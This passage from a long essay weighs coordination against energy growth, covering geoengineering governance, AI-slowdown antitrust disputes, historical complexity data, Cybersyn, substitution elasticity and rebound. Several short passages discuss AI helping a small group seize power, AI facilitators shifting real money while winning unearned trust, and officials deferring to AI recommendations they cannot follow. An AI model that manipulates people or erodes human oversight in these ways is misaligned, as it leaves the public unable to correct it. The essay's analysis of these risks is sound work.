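If a monsoon failed after the flights began, the affected countries would want to know whether the aerosols were responsible. Better models could narrow the uncertainty, but governments seeking compensation and governments that might have to pay it would have reasons to favour different models. Some countries might accept the cooling only because others had promised to keep cutting emissions, and they would have no way to enforce that promise. And since temperatures would jump if the flights stopped, whoever controlled the aircraft could threaten everyone else with stopping them.

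Governments have barely started on these questions. At the 2024 United Nations Environment Assembly, they could not agree even to set up an expert group on the subject, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal for one. Physics and engineering determine aerosols' energy-equivalent factor of around 500, but using aerosols peacefully depends on an agreement that governments have not reached.

### When competitors agree to slow down

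Slowing AI development would take no new equipment and save energy. Each company might be willing to slow down if it were sure the others would too, but each also stands to gain by continuing while its rivals wait. Forethought expects that without coordination, competition will push developers to go as fast as they can.

Antitrust law can also make agreement difficult. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety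 work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law deliberately obstructs this kind of coordination because companies that agree to produce less usually want to raise prices. A promise to slow down looks much the same whether it protects the public or exploits it. Tools that let companies check one another's promises would make both safety agreements and cartels more stable. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help price-fixers, crime rings and people plotting a coup. A law that set the pace for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, but it would bind only companies in its jurisdiction.

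### One authority and its mistakes

A single authority can get past most of these obstacles quickly because it can demand information, enforce promises and decide whose interests come first. A singleton would have this advantage on a planetary scale. The AI coordinator in *Worse Together* had much the same advantage on a smaller scale, since it saw every user's request and no other agent could overrule it.

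Such an authority is dangerous because nobody can correct it when it is wrong. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him, officials learned to keep quiet, and the famine went on. Arithmetic supports Bostrom's worry about a world with no better-run neighbour. If ten independent regions each had a 20% chance of adopting a disastrous policy, the chance that all ten would do so is about one in ten million. If one government with the same chance of error chose for all ten, the chance would be 20%. Ten regions that all take advice from the same AI model may be no safer than they would be under that one government.

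AI may also make power easier to seize. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. Their refusal to obey orders has been an important check on rulers, and the machines that replace them might not refuse.

Governments also need legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to decide even when a decision goes against them. Without it, an authority has to spend heavily on monitoring people and forcing them to comply. Legitimacy can take a long time to build. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and experts worked out new rules for allocating donated kidneys through repeated public consultation. Both doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

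AI could speed up such consultations, but it might also gain trust it hasn't earned. In the charity experiments, the AI facilitators changed some charities' shares of real money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues found that participants reported more trust in the process under those same conditions. Participants preferred the facilitators mainly because discussions felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than before.

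In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

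In a reply that appeared in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. None of the three executives argued publicly for rule by AI, so their stated positions are closer than the headlines make them appear.

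Amodei's distinction is sound, but planetary coordination would often blur it. An AI is completing a task when it adjusts aerosol doses every week within limits set by an elected body, but it is governing if it chooses those limits. If the officials who review its recommendations cannot follow its reasoning and risk being blamed for a drought whenever they refuse, they may end up approving whatever limits it recommends.

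## Whether energy or organisation came first in past societies

If coordination limits civilisations, past societies should have stopped growing when their organisation was inadequate and started again when it improved. If energy is the limit, growth should have followed better crops, stronger animals and new fuels. Researchers have evidence on both going back about 10,000 years but disagree about how to interpret it.

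### Energy and organisation rose together

In *The Measure of Civilization*, the historian Ian Morris scored Eastern and Western societies over 15,000 years on four traits: energy capture per person, organisation, information technology and war-making capacity. All four rose enormously, so the overall increases can't show which one drove the others.

The index is also a poor guide to the early effects of information, because Morris measures every period against the level reached in 2000. According to *Ian Morris* (2015), a reader's notes on his work, information technology rose eightyfold in the twentieth century while energy capture per person only doubled. Information technology in 1900 therefore gets little more than 1% of its score for 2000, and the invention of writing barely raises the score.

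Morris's energy estimates are more useful. Around AD 1, people at the core of the Roman Empire captured about 47 gigajoules each per year, counting food, fodder, fuel and building materials. People in the most developed part of Song China captured about the same in 1100, even though China by then had printing, paper money and a civil service that recruited by examination, all of which Rome lacked. No society got far past that level until Britain began to burn coal on a large scale, and by 2000 the Western figure was about 350 gigajoules.

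This looks like an energy limit that better administration could not raise. A supporter of coordination could reply that the coal had always been in the ground, but people's ability to organise mines, canals and investment had changed. The Roman figure is also uncertain. The economic historian Paolo Malanima, who counts fewer things as energy, estimates less than half as much.

### Size first, then writing and money

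The best historical evidence for an information limit comes from Seshat, a databank of the features of past societies, recorded century by century. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) analysed 285 polities (politically independent societies, from villages to empires) in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. An earlier team had condensed 51 variables into nine: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

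That team had applied principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables that captures the most variation between cases, then the combination that captures the most of what remains. The first combination accounted for 77% of the variation. All nine variables increase along it, so it works as a score for overall complexity, with zero as the average. The second accounted for only 6%. It rises with writing, money and texts and falls with territory and population, so a high score means a polity has better information systems than expected for its size.

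The earlier team had focused on the overall score and concluded that societies become complex in much the same way everywhere. Shin and colleagues plotted the average information score against the overall score and found a zigzag. Information grows more slowly than size until overall complexity reaches about −2.5, which they call the Scale Threshold. Upper Egypt was near this point around 3600 BC. Information then grows faster than size until about −0.5, the Information Threshold, after which size again grows faster.

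Japan's Kansai region shows the later part of this sequence. Its overall score rose from −0.57 in AD 400 to 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. Over those two centuries it acquired a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and Chinese-style fiscal policies, and its ruling clan greatly expanded its territory. Shin and colleagues presume that the new methods helped make the expansion possible.

They infer that growth stalls, or at least becomes harder, when a polity's writing and money are too primitive for its size. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* offers some support, noting that many societies shrank because they never developed institutions to control larger areas. But the zigzag shows only a change in relative growth, since a polity can keep expanding in the middle stage while its information systems improve faster.

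The final stage could also result partly from how Seshat measures information. A state that already has written histories, scientific texts and paper money can score little higher on these variables, while its population can keep rising. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain why the most complex polities look so alike. They also describe the thresholds as porous, and they drew their main conclusions by inspecting graphs rather than by formally testing cause and effect.

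### Farming and cavalry

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested possible causes of social complexity in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, using a larger release of Seshat that covered 373 societies in 35 regions. They asked which features of a society in one century best predicted its size, hierarchy and government in the next. They tried 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations, taking into account how large and complex each society already was.

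| Possible cause | Size | Hierarchy | Specialised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |
| Other military technology | Weak | Clear | Clear |
| Productivity of farming | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Time since farming began | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Money, markets, irrigation and public works | None | None | None |

"Weak" effects here are not statistically significant, and "none" means the best model did not include the cause. Information systems had a weak positive effect on two of the three outcomes.

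For size, the best model is

S_next = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C.

S measures size on a logarithmic scale, where 6 corresponds to about a million people. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and C is 0 without iron and cavalry and 2 with both. With a yield of one tonne and 4,000 years of farming, the equation settles at about 50,000 people. Doubling the yield raises that to roughly 150,000, while adding iron and cavalry instead raises it to just over a million. These totals are rough because the published coefficients are rounded, but iron and cavalry increase the total more than tenfold on any plausible rounding.

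This is a serious problem for the claim that information was the limit, because better records should have predicted growth if they had regularly set it off. Turchin and colleagues also compared their best model with models that combined farming with information, money, public works and similar causes. Those models did worse by 23 to 63 points on a standard measure of fit, where a difference of 10 points is decisive.

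Information could still have been necessary for growth even if it didn't start it. Turchin and colleagues accept that money and public works probably help to sustain large states. Their regression also estimates effects across societies of every size, so it could miss a bottleneck that affects only mid-sized societies, which is where Shin and colleagues found one.

The results don't simply favour energy either. Farming supplies energy as food, but cavalry mattered mainly because it made war more dangerous. States that could not raise armies and taxes lost to states that could, so military pressure rewarded good organisation. On this reading, societies were held back more by weak reasons to cooperate than by a limited ability to process information.

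*Rise of the war machines*, a companion study, found that the size and government of individual states played no major role in the development of military technology. This makes it less likely that the technology resulted from state growth rather than causing it. World population, links between regions, iron and horse riding were better predictors. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, and empires of over 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after it reached each major region of Eurasia. Turchin and colleagues report that maximum empire size then stayed near that level for almost two millennia, until gunpowder, although the Mongol Empire was briefly far larger. Paper, printing and paper money came into use during that period.

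Horses also carry messages and supplies, so some of the cavalry effect may come from faster communication and transport. The Aztecs had a capital of at least 150,000 people but controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, because their armies and supplies moved on foot. The Incas had llamas to carry loads and built a much larger empire, although they kept records with knotted cords instead of writing.

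Turchin and colleagues found one sign that organisation may have helped societies obtain more energy. Specialised government was followed by slightly higher farm yields.

### Gaps in the record

Missing data in Seshat have already invalidated one prominent result. In 2019 Whitehouse, Turchin and others reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that 61% of the data points on such gods were missing, and that Whitehouse's team had counted them as evidence that the belief was absent. When Beheim's group excluded the missing points, the order reversed. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. Historians also objected that research assistants, rather than specialists, had coded much of the material.

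The studies of size and information handle gaps in the data more carefully. They use multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data. But if the method estimates a society's writing partly from its population, it may make the two appear to rise together more closely than they did. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) places polities on similar axes, scale and "computation", but avoids this problem by using no imputed values.

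Repeating the analysis with other methods is only a limited check. *The two types of society* used a different statistical technique and largely replicated earlier findings, including a division of societies into two broad groups. But it used the same databank, so any coding errors would carry over. Shin and colleagues had also found two clusters in Seshat and concluded that they were probably an artefact of when each region's records begin.

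The choice of societies also matters. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that Seshat focuses largely on complex, settled societies and records them at century intervals. If a state adopted writing and doubled its territory within the same century, as may have happened in Kansai, the data cannot show which came first. Shin and colleagues found no small societies with sophisticated information systems, but their sample left out the Maya, who had a full writing system and lived in many rival city-states.

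### The energy cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, doubts that organisation can replace energy. Societies solve problems by adding specialists, rules, officials and information, and each addition takes energy, labour, money or time. They use the solutions that take the least effort first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same effort. He writes that complexity "often compels the production of energy, rather than following its abundance".

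If Tainter is right, organisation often comes first, but it then increases the demand for energy. In early modern Europe, several states enlarged their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700 without gaining lasting security, because their rivals did the same. These states supported their larger armies with resources from overseas and later with fossil fuels.

Some of his evidence for diminishing returns is weak. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care and finds that the ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. Lifespans can't triple when spending does, so the ratio was almost bound to fall. It also leaves out everything medicine does besides prolonging life, such as relieving pain.

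His Roman and Byzantine cases are more persuasive. After decades of invasion and civil war in the third century, the emperors Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army and built a larger, more complex government to support it. They raised taxes, conscripted labour and dictated people's occupations. Some peasants abandoned their land, which reduced the harvest the state could tax. In 476, Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

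The eastern half of the empire, usually called Byzantium, had the same kind of government and survived, so complexity alone cannot explain the fall of the West, though the East was richer and could better afford it. *Demographic-Structural Theory and the Roman Dominate* suggests that the West began to decline after 350 because it had too many aristocrats, who fought one another.

Byzantium's own crisis came later. From 541, plague killed between a quarter and a third of the population, and in the seventh century Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, the empire's wealthiest provinces. The emperor Heraclius had already halved official pay in 616. Around 659 the government halved military pay again, and still lacked the money to pay it.

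Byzantium responded by simplifying. It gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service, so they could support themselves. The government needed fewer officials to collect taxes and pay troops, and it merged provincial civil administration into the army. Tainter argues that soldiers also fought better because they were defending their own farms. The empire regained Greece and the southern Balkans in the eighth century and nearly doubled in size after 840.

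Cutting soldiers' pay to a quarter does not amount to an energy-equivalent factor of 4, because they still had to eat, and food the treasury had paid for now came from their farms. The actual saving came from needing fewer officials and moving less food and money, and nobody has measured it. Byzantium also gave up a good deal, as its cities shrank to fortified hilltops and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

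Some historians doubt that the government handed out land in a single reform, since the earliest surviving laws on soldiers' holdings date from the tenth century. Strong city walls and a good navy also helped Byzantium survive. Even so, the case complicates Shin and colleagues' sequence, because the state recovered and later expanded after simplifying its administration.

### Chile's telex network

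A modern case comes closer to the claim that coordination can make up for scarce resources. In 1971 the British management theorist Stafford Beer began designing Cybersyn, a system that would link Chile's nationalised firms to a central computer in Santiago. It was an attempt at computer planning under the socialist president Salvador Allende.

According to Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), the Spanish translation of her 2006 history, the government routinely used only the system's telex network, which sent typed messages between offices and factories. The economic simulator remained experimental, and the operations room never went into service.

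In October 1972 a truck owners' association with 40,000 members went on strike against plans for a state-run competitor, and shopkeepers, bank employees and professionals joined in. Fernando Flores, the official in charge of Cybersyn, set up an emergency centre that monitored 2,000 telexes a day from across the country. Gustavo Silva, an official at the state development agency, later told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. Americas Quarterly puts the blockade at 50,000 trucks and reports that officials worked out which unions were loyal and which roads were open, and guided the 200 trucks into Santiago.

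The loyal trucks did not do all the work of the missing ones, so coordination did not make each truck as useful as 200. In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, the economist Sebastian Edwards (2026) estimates that the strike cut industrial output by about 9%. He used monthly data from 20 sectors to predict how badly the loss of trucking should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points.

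That is suggestive but not conclusive, because four sectors picked at random would show an advantage this large about one time in ten. The protected sectors also tended to have state-owned firms, simple supply chains and army help with distribution, so the telexes cannot explain all of the advantage. Edwards found no measurable benefit from priority status in food and drink, which needed the most coordination.

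People outside the network also mattered, as workers kept factories running and neighbourhood committees distributed food. The strike ended only after Allende made a political concession by bringing three senior military officers into his cabinet. No message system could have replaced that concession. Less than a year later, the armed forces overthrew him.

After the strike, Cybersyn's telexes gave the government daily reports on production and transport with figures only a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect. This gain in speed took hardly any energy. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project a "masterful branding effort", which is a fair description of the operations room but too harsh a description of the telexes.

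### From past societies to AI

None of these studies measured how much a society achieved with each unit of energy, so none provides an energy-equivalent factor. Energy and organisation were also hard to separate in farming societies. Most useful energy came from crops, wood, people and animals, so a state that conquered a province gained both energy and people to organise. A modern country can double its electricity supply without increasing its population, so the old link between size and energy is a weak guide to the future.

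AI also differs from the information systems in the historical record. Writing, coins and telexes store or carry information, but people still have to read it and decide what to do. AI can make many of those decisions, so the weak effect of information in Turchin and colleagues' results doesn't prove that AI's effect would be weak. Tainter's argument applies more directly. If AI reduces the resources needed for coordination, societies may do more of it, as Americans did between 1870 and 1970. Byzantium saved resources by abolishing administrative work, but societies with AI may keep that work because it would require fewer resources.

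The role of war is more worrying for planetary coordination. If large states became well organised mainly because badly organised ones lost to their neighbours, a united planet would lack the pressure that did most to produce cooperation in the past. A shared danger such as climate change might take its place, but countries that fail to cooperate against it do not suffer for that failure as they did when a neighbour could invade. An AI that coordinated the whole planet would seldom have what Chile's telex operators had, which was an immediate emergency and a government whose single aim was to keep supplies moving.

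## Whether energy and coordination are substitutes in an economy

The historical record shows energy and organisation rising together, but not how far one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If energy becomes 10% more expensive relative to another input, and firms respond by using 5% less energy per unit of that input, σ is 0.5. If firms can't change the proportions at all, as when every lorry needs exactly one driver, σ is 0.

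### What the formula allows

Suppose an economy produces its output Y from energy E and coordination C. The standard formula with a constant σ is

Y = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

All three quantities start at 1, and a is the weight of energy, equal to its share of costs at the start. With σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.1/E + 0.9/C).

If energy stays at 1, ten times as much coordination raises output to 5.3, and a hundred times as much raises it to 9.2. However large C becomes, the term 0.1/E stays at 0.1, so output never exceeds 10. The table gives output for other values of σ, with E still at 1.

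| σ | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | Limit as C keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 6.8 | 28 | 61 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | None |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 816 | None |

When σ is 1 or more, output can grow forever without more energy. When σ is above 1, an economy can produce output with no energy at all. At σ = 2, for example, it would produce 0.81 units of output for each unit of coordination. This can't be literally true of an economy that makes steel, because making steel requires energy.

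When σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling on how much coordination alone can raise output, and that ceiling is very sensitive to σ. It passes 526, the factor that separates humanity from Type I, once σ exceeds about 0.73. Even then, reaching 526 could take far more coordination than we have today, about 54,000 times as much if σ is 0.75.

The formula limits the gains from energy too, and more tightly. With σ at 0.5 and coordination fixed at 1, 526 times as much energy would raise output by only 11%. A supporter of coordination could fairly say that energy growth alone is the worse bet. The limit also means that some gains from coordination have no energy-equivalent factor, since no amount of energy could raise output to 5.3 in this example. For those gains, the number to compare with 526 is output per unit of energy.

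All of this is illustrative, because nobody has measured C, the stand-in for coordination. It has no unit, so it isn't clear what "ten times as much coordination" would mean. Wallis and North estimated how much the United States spent on coordination, not how much coordination it got for the money. The nearest empirical estimates compare energy with capital and labour combined, which include coordination along with machines, physical effort and skill.

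### Two centuries of Swedish growth

In *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, Stern and Kander (2011) fitted a formula of this type to Swedish data. They counted food, fodder and firewood as energy, as well as coal, oil and electricity. Their estimates of σ range from 0.64 to 0.69, and they suspect these may be too high.

The main clue is that the value of Sweden's energy fell from about 90% of GDP in 1800 to just over 10% in 2000. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 1, energy's share of costs would have stayed the same however abundant energy became. If σ is below 1, the price of an increasingly abundant input falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share shrinks. Energy can therefore be a small part of an economy's costs and still be essential.

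Stern and Kander also simulated what would have happened if parts of this history had stood still.

| What stays as it was in 1800 | GDP per person in 2000, as a share of the actual level |
|---|---|
| Total energy use | 42% |
| The quality of the energy, such as electricity in place of firewood | 79% |
| Technology for getting more from energy | 24% |
| Technology for getting more from labour | 28% |

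The first row is encouraging for the coordination argument. With no more energy than in 1800, and about four times the population, Swedes would still have become several times richer, but only because they kept getting more from each unit of energy. When Stern and Kander held the factors in the first three rows constant together, income per person fell to a third of its 1800 level.

Better organisation of work would appear mainly in the last row, mixed with education and better tools. That row became the main source of growth after 1950, when energy was plentiful. In the model, though, growth eventually stops if energy supply, energy quality and energy technology all stop improving, however much better people get at using labour. Substitution is also limited because making and maintaining capital takes energy, including the chips and data centres that AI-enabled coordination would need.

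Stern and Kander acknowledge that the simulations are not realistic histories, because savings, population and invention would have responded to scarce energy. Their model also implies that the technology for using labour got worse between 1850 and 1900, which is hard to believe. And they concede that energy's share might have fallen because the economy moved away from energy-intensive sectors, with a σ of 1 within each sector. *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden* attributes more than a third of growth between 1850 and 1950 to energy and better ways of using it, which leaves most of the growth to other causes.

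### Inventing a way round the limit

Over a year or two, firms can hardly replace energy at all. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied fossil fuels in the United States since 1949 and found that the share of output spent on fuel rose and fell almost exactly with the price of fuel. This happens when firms can't cut back, because if the price doubles and they burn as much per unit of output as before, the share doubles too. The estimated σ is close to 0, which is the top row of the first table, where extra coordination achieves nothing.

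Over decades, however, the same data show that energy-saving technology hardly improved for many years before the oil shocks of the 1970s, then improved rapidly. Progress in saving capital and labour slowed at about the same time. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that researchers and firms put their effort into saving whichever input has become expensive.

Invention can do this because σ describes what is possible with a given technology. Suppose a factory needs one unit of energy and one unit of coordination for each tonne of goods. With one unit of energy it can make only one tonne, and a second unit of coordination adds nothing. If engineers then invent a process that needs half as much energy per tonne, one unit of energy and two of coordination make two tonnes. Output has doubled with no extra energy, even though σ is 0 under both processes.

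Hassler and colleagues project that fossil fuel's share of US output will settle at around 7%, while consumption grows by about 1.9% a year. Without research directed at saving energy, the share would climb towards 100%. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) presents a global model that also combines low substitution in the short run with much higher substitution later. Casey (2017) gets a similar contrast from a model in which a machine's energy needs are fixed once a firm installs it, but new machines can be designed to use less.

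These models are not good evidence that invention can keep replacing energy for centuries. At 1.9% a year, consumption would multiply by 526 in about 330 years, yet Hassler and colleagues expect fossil fuel use to peak within a couple of decades of their study and then fall. Their model leaves out solar and nuclear power, which could fill part of the gap. But it also sets no limit on how far energy-saving technology can improve, whereas the energy needed to make steel from ore can fall only by a factor of about 3. Consumption could grow 526-fold on fixed energy only if people came to want mostly things whose energy use has no such floor, or a very distant one, such as computation.

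Research done by AI could change the trade-off between saving energy and saving capital and labour. Hassler and colleagues assume a fixed total amount of research, so faster progress in saving energy means slower progress in saving the other two. Millions of AI researchers would make that total much larger, so both kinds of progress could speed up together. They could also work on increasing the energy supply, which would relax the limit on energy directly.

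Whether AI research would go into saving energy depends on prices. Spending on fossil fuel has mostly been less than 5% of US output, so a company usually gains more from an AI that saves wages than from one that saves fuel. This might change on its own if AI makes labour and planning abundant while energy remains scarce. With σ below 1, energy's share of costs would then rise, and research would shift towards saving energy. A tax on energy would create the incentive sooner. Either way, the inventions would save energy only as people replace furnaces, engines and buildings.

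### How fast the world economy is saving energy

Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, was about 30% lower in 2025 than in 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). Output per unit of energy therefore rose by a factor of 1.43 in 25 years, equivalent to a gain of about 0.015 on the Kardashev index. Coordination can account for only part of this increase.

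The annual fall in energy intensity slowed to about 1.3% between 2019 and 2024, then rose to nearly 2% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. China accounts for much of the change, since its annual improvement dropped from nearly 4% in the 2010s to 0.6% and then recovered to over 3%. Some of the 2025 gain came from replacing coal power with renewables, which don't lose most of their primary energy as heat. The IEA's *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of efficiency* (2026) indicates that 2026 has been unusual too, so a single year's figure is a weak guide to the trend.

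If output per unit of energy rose 2% a year, it would take about 310 years to increase 526-fold, the same time exponential energy growth would take to reach Type I. KPMG's *2026 statistical review of world energy* (2026) contrasts the actual rate of 2% with the 4% goal that governments set at the COP28 climate summit. Even at 4%, the increase would take about 150 years, if physics allowed efficiency to keep improving that long.

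Efficiency standards are a form of coordination, since they make every manufacturer improve at once. According to the IEA, governments in 2025 weakened or delayed standards covering 30% of world energy demand and tightened those covering 17%. The knowledge needed to make efficient cars and boilers was still available, but governments chose to require less use of it.

Energy use per unit of output can fall while total energy use rises. Economists call this relative decoupling, and it happened in 2025, when world output grew by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%. In absolute decoupling, output grows while energy use falls. Some countries have achieved this. Britain uses about a quarter less primary energy than it did in the early 2000s, and its economy is larger, although it now imports more of its energy-intensive goods. The world as a whole has not achieved absolute decoupling for any sustained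 period.

Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 articles for *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions, part II*. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon dioxide, but lasting absolute decoupling was rare. Useful exergy, roughly the part of energy that performs work after conversion losses, showed little decoupling from GDP, even in relative terms. This suggests that economies saved primary energy largely by converting it more efficiently, and still needed about as much useful work per unit of output. Better engines and power stations would explain those savings more easily than better coordination would.

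### Is energy use tied to everything ever produced?

The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett argues that the world economy cannot decouple from energy at all. He treats civilisation as a physical system that needs a constant flow of energy to maintain what it has built. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands*, added up all the economic output in history, adjusted for inflation, and called the total W. They found that world energy use E followed

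E = λW,

with λ nearly constant between 1980 and 2017, at about 5.9 watts for every thousand dollars (at 2010 prices) ever produced.

If this holds, energy use must rise as long as the economy produces anything, because each year's output adds to W. Coordination that raised output would make energy use rise faster, so it could not replace energy growth.

Critics reject both the definition and the inference. Economists usually subtract wear and loss from wealth, but in W a meal eaten in 1950 counts as much as a still-working dam of the same price. In *Psychohistory Revisited* (2011), Cullenward, Schipper and colleagues disputed Garrett's earlier claim that physics could determine the economy's future in this way. Britain's energy use has fallen while its accumulated output has kept rising. Garrett can reply that the relation applies only to the world as a whole, because trade links countries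 so closely.

The near-constant ratio of energy use to accumulated output is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose accumulated output starts at 60 times annual output, and annual output grows by 2.8% a year while energy use grows by 2%, with no connection between the two rates. The ratio still stays within 3% of its starting value for 37 years, because accumulated output responds slowly to growth in annual output. Over the following 37 years, the ratio falls by 15%. Garrett's figures could come from a similar coincidence, and several more decades of data would help to show whether they do.

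These objections don't refute Garrett's more modest point that roads, cities and power grids built decades ago still need energy for upkeep and use. The world therefore can't cut its energy use as quickly as it can improve its plans.

### When savings lead to more use

Better coordination makes energy services cheaper, and people then use more of them. The dispatcher who merged two half-empty loads cut the diesel needed from 60 litres to 40, an expected saving of 20. Suppose that happened across a whole industry:

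1. Deliveries become cheaper, so customers order 15% more of them. Fuel use rises from 40 litres to 46.
2. Customers still have money left over and spend it on other things, such as flights, that take 4 litres to provide. The total is now 50.
3. Lower demand makes fuel cheaper for everybody else, and cheaper transport helps the economy grow. Together these add another 4 litres, for a total of 54.

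The actual saving is 6 litres out of an expected 20. The other 14 litres are the rebound, which is 70% of the expected saving. If the total had ended above 60 litres, the rebound would have exceeded 100%, which economists call backfire.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of expected energy savings across an economy. Many of those studies simulate whole economies, and their results depend heavily on the σ that the modellers choose. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, estimated rebound of 78% to 101% after two years for the United States and four large European economies. Their method attributes to efficiency any change in energy use that prices and output don't explain. This could include other influences,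 such as a shift towards less energy-intensive industries, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

If technology lets each unit of energy do 10% more and the price of energy doesn't change, firms reduce their energy use per unit of output by only about (1 − σ) × 10%. With σ at 0.65, close to the Swedish estimates, the reduction is 3.5%, which means a rebound of about 65% before counting any growth in output. This complicates the coordination argument, because a high σ would let an economy grow without more energy but would also give firms a strong reason to use more energy whenever energy services became cheaper.

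An improvement still has value despite rebound. The merged lorries carry more goods with less fuel than before, and the extra flights benefit the people who take them. Rebound matters most to someone who wants total energy use to stay flat, and much less to someone who only wants more services per unit of energy.

AI's own electricity use seems to follow the same pattern. Newer chips and models do a given task with less electricity and at lower cost, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, by the IEA's figures, and accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand. If data centres' efficiency improved as fast as that of the best supercomputers, which has doubled about every 2.6 years, they did roughly 50% more computation than in 2024. Not all of this growth is rebound, because many people use AI more for things it couldn't do before, and would have done so even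 if the price of each task hadn't fallen.

Rebound could also reduce the savings that AI makes elsewhere. Known uses of AI could save 3% by 2035, but less than 1.5% would be left if rebound cancelled more than half of that. Governments could prevent this by capping total energy use, or by taxing energy enough to stop its services from becoming cheaper. But a cap holds E constant in the production function. If σ is below 1 and invention doesn't keep pace, the economy then reaches the ceiling on what coordination can add.

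## Using AI to get more energy, on Earth and around the Sun

The ceiling on what coordination can add applies only while the energy supply stays fixed. Many people who expect AI to advance quickly think the supply will grow, because they see AI mainly as a source of labour. If machines can build and maintain power stations without human workers, civilisation can climb the Kardashev scale in the ordinary way, but much faster.

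The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra holds a strong version of this view. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light within a year or two. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts a slower progression in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and nanotechnology comes last.

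Coordination matters most in the first stage. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots take over the work, with better-run organisations contributing a factor of about 3. After that, growth depends on how fast robots can build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that with abundant AI and today's physical technology, the first doublings would take about a year each.

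### Solar power built by robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar figure from data on American industry. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs.

Energy would be the slowest part to expand. In an economy run on solar electricity, steelworks could make enough steel to replace themselves in about 19 days, but power stations would need about 19 months to generate the electricity needed to replace them. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Binder therefore asks how quickly a solar power system could reproduce if engineers designed it only for that.

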